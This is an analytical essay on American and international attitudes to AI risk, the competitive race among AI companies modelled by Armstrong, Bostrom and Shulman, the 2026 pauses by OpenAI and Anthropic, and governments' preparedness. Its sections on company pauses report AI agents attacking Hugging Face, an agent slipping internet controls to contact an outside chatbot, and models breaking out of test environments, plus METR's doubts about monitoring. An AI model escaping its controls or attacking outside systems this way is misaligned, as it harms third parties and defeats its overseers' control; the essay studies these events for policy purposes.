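Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will make voters pay attention to AI, which is the argument for expecting a warning shot. A voter with a sick child and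 an unaffordable mortgage may care a good deal about AI and still rank it third, so The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far.

### Having no way to act

A worried voter may also rank AI low because no candidate offers a way to do anything about it. How much an issue should count in a vote depends on how much it matters and how much the candidates differ on it. Suppose a voter thinks AI matters five times as much as health care, but the choice of candidate would settle a fifth of what is at stake in health care and only a hundredth of what is at stake in AI. Health care should still decide the vote, because 1 × 0.2 is four times 5 × 0.01.

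Many Americans see little difference between the parties on AI. In AP-NORC's September survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, according to Labow. Thirty-nine per cent trusted neither party, and most of the rest trusted both equally. More than half the public therefore had no reason to vote for one party over the other because of AI. A question about which issues matter "to your vote" will not count these people, even if AI frightens them.

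People can't easily influence AI companies as customers either. Rutgers found that 48 per cent of people who use AI every day are worried about it. These worried users are in the same position as Grace's customer with the cheap AI lawyer. Appealing to the companies looks no more promising to most people, since 74 per cent told a Quinnipiac University poll that they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

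Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. He expects self-driving trucks to run on the motorway day and night, and he seriously brought up the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Theusch is paying attention to AI, but he sees a danger that he can't reduce alone. Olson's account of collective action therefore fits him better than Caplan's account of pleasant errors, since nothing suggests that he finds comfort in a false belief.

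Most people want the government to act instead. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, 74 per cent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent in April 2025. In September about eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Members of both parties gave similar answers, so a politician could take up the cause without alienating either party's voters. The claim that incentives make people inattentive is therefore wrong about what ordinary Americans think of AI, though it is closer to the truth about what they do. Their inaction seems to come less from a lack of foresight than from the lack of anything effective that one person can do.

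### Concern in other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most of the other countries Pew surveyed. In early 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 per cent each, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea.

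The United States is not among the countries least worried about AI, even though its companies lead the industry and its pension funds own much of their stock. South Korea also profits from AI, as a leading maker of memory chips, and it better fits the prediction that commercial interests reduce worry. The comparison can't settle much because countries differ in so many other ways, but it doesn't support the idea that a country's share of the profits makes its people complacent.

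In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024. Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. The demand for rules is evidently not limited to America. However, both surveys measured concern and attitudes, and Britons who want AI laws may still rank them far below the health service, just as Americans rank them far below inflation.

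### Whether attention is a fixed stock

People often argue about AI as though the public had a fixed amount of attention, so that more attention to extinction must mean less for discrimination or job losses. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets partly relies on this assumption. The argument that economic incentives lead society to ignore long-term risks can use the same assumption in reverse, since people worrying about this month's electricity bill might then worry less about advanced AI than they should.

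In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber wrote that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one danger leaves them less able to worry about others. She cited research on farmers in Argentina, who worried less about the climate as they worried more about politics.

Covid-19 was a much larger test of whether worry is finite, because it suddenly frightened almost everybody. Darrick Evensen and colleagues asked 1,858 people in Britain about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Their concern about the climate hardly changed, though it should have fallen sharply if worry were finite. In 2023, Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues reported that people in China, Italy and the United States paid less attention to climate change as they paid more to the virus, but did not find that people worried less about the climate. They concluded that attention may be finite even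 if worry is not.

This matches the difference between salience and concern. A person can tell a pollster that they are very worried about fifteen dangers, but they can rank only one of them first. If AI climbs from 29th to 19th on a list, ten other issues each have to drop a place. Space on a newspaper's front page and time in a legislature are also limited, so more for AI means less for other issues.

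In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about AI catastrophe reduces concern about AI's immediate harms. In three experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various effects of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms. In general, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

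The experiments are good evidence that people can become more concerned about one AI danger without becoming less concerned about others. They are weaker evidence about how much attention people give each danger, because participants could rate every danger highly without choosing among them. Participants also read only a few headlines, whereas over months of real news coverage, an editor who runs a story about superintelligence has to leave out something else.

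In a December 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI policy, examined whether warnings about extinction, which had become common that spring, had drawn attention away from AI's present harms. He looked at Google searches, Twitter follower counts for critics of those harms, funding for organisations that work on them, and new government policies. He also considered whether worry about climate change had drawn attention away from other environmental problems. He found little reason to think that extinction had pushed present harms aside. For instance, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with discrimination and workers' rights as well as with the most powerful models.

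Grunewald did not consider any single piece of his evidence conclusive. Interest in everything to do with AI was growing quickly in 2023, so present harms could have gained searches and followers, but fewer than they would have gained without the attention to extinction. It does seem clear that people who heard about extinction did not stop caring about present harms.

### Jobs, bills and data centres

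Hoes and Gilardi's main result, like Grunewald's, concerns whether talk of extinction draws attention away from nearer problems. The incentive argument depends on the opposite effect, that nearer problems draw attention away from extinction risk. There is less evidence on this, and it is mixed.

Jobs and electricity bills have helped make AI a political issue. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans' concern about AI's environmental effects grew over the preceding year. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 72 per cent of respondents said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, and 21 per cent said they would support one.

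Data centres are an unusually easy target for collective action. The noise and new power lines affect a few thousand residents, who can go to a council meeting where two hundred people will be noticed and the council can refuse permission. In the terms of Grace's threshold, p is large and c is one evening. Someone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction has no such meeting to attend, so people may campaign against data centres rather than superintelligence even if they think superintelligence is worse.

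People who worry about AI taking jobs often also worry about losing control of it. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said protecting workers should be a high priority for the government's approach to AI, and nearly the same share said so about keeping AI under human control. At least six in ten must therefore have said both. Theusch raised both driverless trucks and killer robots in one interview. This overlap is not what one would expect if worry about jobs crowded out worry about control.

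Economic concerns about AI are more likely to displace long-term risk among politicians, who have limited airtime. Blue Rose Research tested more than a thousand short videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that economic populism about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its sample script includes a prediction that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, but no mention of loss of control. It also includes a promise to guarantee viewers a job, health care and protection from losing their homes, all at the expense of corporations and billionaires. The firm advises that talk of policy details, timelines and regulation is "missing the point" for voters. A candidate who follows this advice will talk about AI often but seldom mention the long-term risk.

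So it matters what the candidate promises. A company can settle a dispute over a data centre by paying the neighbours' electricity bills, and a government can settle a dispute over jobs by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. Neither would reduce the danger from advanced AI, and both might remove voters' main reason for opposing the companies. A rule that slowed development of the most powerful systems until outsiders had tested them would help both the truck driver and the person afraid of extinction. Many people support something similar. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 30 per cent said companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

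## What AI companies do when safety costs them a lead

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, and in September 2026 the heads of the largest ones said they wanted the same. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival, so its sacrifices for safety are better evidence of its priorities than its leaders' statements.

### How a race can make careful people take risks

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

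c − s.

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and there is no disaster. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent. Its chance of winning without a disaster is 53.6 per cent (0.595 × 0.9), so it does better by cutting safety. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting in response to each other until their safety levels reach 0.5.

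At that level, a further cut of 0.01 would make a team about 1 percentage point more likely to win, but also make its AI 1 point more likely to fail. The two effects cancel out, so neither team gains by changing its choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Each team now has a 25 per cent chance of winning safely, half of what it had at the start, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

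For n teams that know nobody's capability, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ / (e × n),

or zero if µ is at least e × n. A larger µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The result depends on what the teams know about each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If all the teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, because otherwise the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

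| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these examples, extra teams and extra enmity always increase the danger. The race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. When enmity is 0.5, the race is less dangerous if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. Extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

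Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, whereas some safety work makes a product better and easier to sell. The model is most useful for showing that every team takes the risk despite knowing the odds exactly. If AI companies are in a race like this, paying more attention to the danger won't be enough to make them careful. Rohin Shah's more hopeful view, that developers would rather be cautious than race, corresponds to a low value of e, and the risk disappears when e is 0.

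The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that the pace of development pressures companies to put speed before managing risks. Two companies have allowed for this pressure in their own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training.

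### The July letter and the September call

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for a way to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the US to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing everyone at once.

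Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected the same day that preaching doom and centralising control was more dangerous. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) contrasts the letter with the 2023 call for a pause, which came from people outside the leading companies.

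These employees gave up very little by signing. They asked for the ability to slow down later, and their employers could keep working at full speed in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter publicly, so few of their staff can have feared for their jobs. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry think about the long-term danger, but it doesn't show what they would give up to reduce it.

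*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training might have freed some chips for paying customers, and so cost OpenAI less than it usually would.

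Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed the same day (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The only step Amodei promised to take alone was to admit outside evaluators. Limits on the speed of development would come first from an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and later from one with authoritarian governments. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

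The two teams in the example need that kind of deal. Both would gain by returning to complete safety, but only if they did so together. But a company that wanted praise for caution without giving anything up might make the same offer.

Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

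### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it gave two reasons: its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. Axios reported that for two weeks OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

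The new security was not good enough, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be looking up information found a gap in the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to 千龙网's Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

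OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It lost 11 days and the affected training run, which it abandoned instead of restarting. The abandoned run may have been the greater loss, depending on how far it had got. Customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services, so the company probably lost little revenue.

OpenAI resumed training after what The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) calls a security overhaul. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's most advanced models now train without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

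These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence of concern about long-term risks, since another attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits or a government order. They also fit Shah's expectation that developers will fix faults as they appear, though OpenAI needed a second pause within five weeks of the first, which suggests that its first fix did not address the underlying cause.

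### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is a better test because no accident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Amodei says the company put off pretraining its next model from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.) Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

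If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is small partly because Anthropic is continuing its research. Its staff can use the six weeks to test better training methods, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November. In that case, the delay also shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks. Three days is less than 1 per cent of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

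Waiting to use new models in AI research may slow progress more than the pretraining delay, because the wait applies to every new model and keeps the best one out of research, while the pretraining delay happens once. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If this rule stayed in place as AI took over more of the research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require, Lifland expects delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. All these estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

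Amodei also says Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This could be the most expensive step, since a company can't earn much from a model most customers can't use. The cost depends on how long the filters take to improve and whether customers leave for a rival.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after its own models broke out of test environments, according to 千龙网. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, their work costs $75 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The products the engineers would otherwise have built might have been worth far more.

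Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Outside evaluators could settle the matter if they had access to the company's training schedule and were free to publish their findings.

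### A limit on capability

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

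An agreement like this needs a measure that everyone accepts. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to cheat. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a company that had reached the limit could train its model to break into computers by rewarding successful attacks, which would make the model more dangerous but no better at predicting text.

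So far the proposal has required almost no sacrifice from OpenAI, because it would restrict the company only once others had agreed. Kaplan gave up slightly more by publishing figures that rivals could use. In the race model, the effect of this kind of openness depends on how hostile the companies are. If two teams already know their own capabilities and then learn each other's, the chance of disaster stays at 67 per cent when enmity is 1, but falls from 56 to 42 per cent when it is 0.5. A binding limit would remove much of the reason to race, but no one can enforce it until companies reveal how capable their models are.

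### Why the risk was low in July

A company could have good safeguards even if it refused to slow down. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

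METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

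The reason for the low risk matters because models keep improving. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance that it would succeed if it tried, so the risk is 0.1 per cent. If a later model is just as likely to try but has a 50 per cent chance of success, the risk rises to 5 per cent, even though nobody has become more careless. To keep the risk at 0.1 per cent, Anthropic would have to make an attempt fifty times less likely or find better ways to stop one.

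METR's findings suggest that competition for a good reputation has not yet made AI safe. Anthropic has staked more of its reputation on safety than most of its rivals, but its safeguards still weren't the main reason for the low risk. The review doesn't show that the company neglected the problem to save money, though. Nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence, so a company that spent much more might have received a similar verdict. Anthropic also let METR see unflattering examples that would have been easier to hide.

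### Unable to stop alone, or unwilling to pay

The companies' behaviour in 2026 has two possible explanations. Their leaders may take the long-term risk seriously but believe that stopping alone would only let a competitor take the lead. Or they may make token gestures that win them praise while they carry on as before.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the more charitable reading with rough numbers. Suppose Amodei thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI first, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. Dropping out of the race would then make the world less safe, so he should ask everyone to slow down but keep going himself if they refuse, which is roughly what he has done.

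But the head of every company can reason in the same way. If the leaders of three companies each give themselves an 80 per cent chance of developing AI safely and the others 60, all three will race, though at least two of them must be wrong about being the safest. Their mistake would resemble the overconfidence that Yudkowsky and Soares blame for many inventors' deaths, and wouldn't come from ignoring the future.

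Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes some sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. He also objects to Amodei's "race to the top" because leading it requires Anthropic to build powerful AI quickly, which makes its rivals hurry too.

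Small sacrifices are expected under both readings, so their size doesn't settle the question. In the race model, teams that fully understand the danger still refuse to be much more careful than their rivals. Sacrifices that a company could easily have avoided are more informative. The July letter and the September endorsements involved so little sacrifice that they fit either reading. OpenAI's abandoned training run and Anthropic's halt to new releases are hard to explain as token gestures, since either company could have attracted nearly as much praise with a smaller step.

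Companies can also be judged by what they do once their rivals say they are willing to slow down. In September the leaders of four companies publicly said they were willing to, yet eleven weeks later Altman and Brockman were still proposing that the companies agree on a limit. This looks bad for the companies, but they face real obstacles. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Zuckerberg had opposed the idea in July, and no American agreement would bind companies in China.

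People who agree that the danger is serious also disagree about how to deal with China. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious about a deal. They want research to resume only if negotiations fail, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. They think making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, which is longer than America's lead.

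On balance, the charitable reading fits the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat better. Both companies gave up things they could have kept, and both asked for limits that would also apply to them. But neither has made a sacrifice large enough to lose its place among the top AI companies, so nobody knows whether either would make one that large.

### Whether founders' control protects a company from the market

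Perhaps a company could make larger sacrifices if its shareholders had no power to object. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it kept almost all control away from the buyers, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, 50.1 per cent of the vote goes with a single share, which the seven co-founders hold together through a separate company.

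Each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

This structure protects Anthropic from some kinds of pressure. An investor who dislikes the six-week delay can't replace the board, and a rival can't take over the company by buying shares. The founders could give up a year's profits for safety work and still keep their jobs.

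Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy more when Anthropic next needs money for data centres. A lower share price would also hurt employees who own stock, and some might leave for a competitor. Customers have no vote either, but they can switch to a better model within days.

OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows how much power employees and investors can have over a company's board without having a vote. The board, which answered to no shareholders, dismissed CEO Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

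Founder control also protects whatever the founders believe. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't make him race or slow down. He opposed the July letter. If Anthropic's founders changed their minds about safety, public shareholders who disagreed could do very little. The trust could replace most of the board, but only if its trustees were willing to oppose the founders.

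Even complete protection from shareholders would not end the race between AI companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams have no investors, yet they cut precautions because they don't want a rival to win.

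## Whether governments have prepared

A government could end such a race by making every company take the same precautions, but on 27 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that governments were falling further behind. According to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the newspaper concluded after more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts that the gap between AI and public policy was one of the widest ever for a technology. Laws from two years earlier were having little effect, bills were stalling without a vote, and many countries were waiting for the United States and China to act first.

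### What preparation would consist of

For advanced AI, a prepared government would have:

- a legal power to halt a dangerous system at once
- technical staff who can judge a model without taking the developer's word for it
- a rule that companies must report serious incidents
- independent testing
- emergency plans that officials have rehearsed
- a budget that pays for all of this

Most of these measures are of little use alone. An official who has the authority to shut down a model but has no one who can examine it must rely on the company's advice or wait until the damage is obvious.

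The table gives a rough picture of late 2026.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to halt a system | No federal law written for AI | Commission can restrict or recall models on the EU market | No law written for AI | Regulators can close public AI services |
| Incident reports | Some states require them | Required for the most capable models | Voluntary | Required for serious cyber incidents |
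| Testing | Voluntary | Companies must test the most capable models | Voluntary | Security assessment before public launch |
| Staff or budget | $10 million a year | About 40 people | About $80 million a year | Unclear |

Emergency plans are harder to compare because governments keep many of them secret.

### The United States

The federal government's testing body is a small part of the Commerce Department that has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has agreements with the major developers to test, before release, whether their models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. These agreements are voluntary, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

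CAISI, the US government's AI safety centre, gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That budget would pay 25 people at the roughly $400,000 Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, with nothing left for computers. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since. The centre has stopped publishing its research.

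In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

Congress has considered a larger budget. In June the House science committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, though Congress must vote separately to provide the money. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*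 (2026). Even $100 million would be less than 5 per cent of the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs (Kornbluh, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, 2026).

President Trump's main measure is an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Tech Policy Press reported that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days. Both versions ruled out any compulsory licence or approval. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead.

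Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. So a model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but poor at hacking would not be covered. Much of the rest of the order is about defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against cyberattack. The law firm A&O Shearman thinks two models with strong hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, changed the administration's approach that spring. Officials evidently can prepare for an AI danger when they have seen it demonstrated and their own systems are at risk.

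Some states require more. A 2025 California law makes large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death. New York has passed a similar law. But a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

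In 2023 Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, that made companies report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A president might try to halt a dangerous model with older emergency powers over commerce or communications, but lawyers could spend weeks arguing about whether those powers applied. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want the largest developers to keep a working off switch, and an expert report for California's governor recommended letting the state order a shutdown. Kornbluh, who favours these proposals, lists them among ideas that legislators had only begun to draft by the end of November.

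### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the strongest law written for advanced AI. It treats a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a possible "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate the model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

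However, the Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, and the Commission did not appoint the 60-member scientific panel that advises on these models until June 2026. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. According to Parekh, it was therefore unclear whether the Act applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This gap is serious because a system could escape human control while its developer is still testing it.

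In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing. The proposal moved the deadline for companies to comply from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Parekh notes that by September some of the key rules had been delayed. The delay shows how slowly Europe carries out its own laws, but it is weak evidence that Europe is neglecting long-term risk, because it did not cover the rules on the most capable models.

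Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and in December 2025 it published findings from tests of over 30 models. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and it has no legal power to compel them. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by early 2026.

Chinese regulators can close an AI service far more easily than American ones. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public, and since November 2025 network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents within hours. The government's 2025 national emergency plan also mentions AI. But officials wrote many of these rules to control political content and fraud, and the 2023 rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to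 the public, so China has much the same gap as Europe.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could close the gap if they covered training and internal use. However, China's cabinet had already put an AI law on its work plan in 2023, so the new promise does not yet count as preparation.

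The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the essay's language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Evidently, some people close to the leadership either take the danger seriously or want to appear to do so.

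The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could matter a great deal if one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks and leaders had an hour to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Trump did not sound eager to go further. A few days later he asked reporters, "Why would I want to do anything?", reasoning that America was ahead.

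### The "morally binding" commitment

Trump made that remark on 29 September, the day he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia signed it. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

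Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that breaks its promise may be embarrassed but won't be fined. The accord also lets each company decide how much its auditors examine, which was Wheeler's objection. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards for them, but Karpf had a similar worry about who would pay Anthropic's outside evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their products, and many of the ratings were far too generous.

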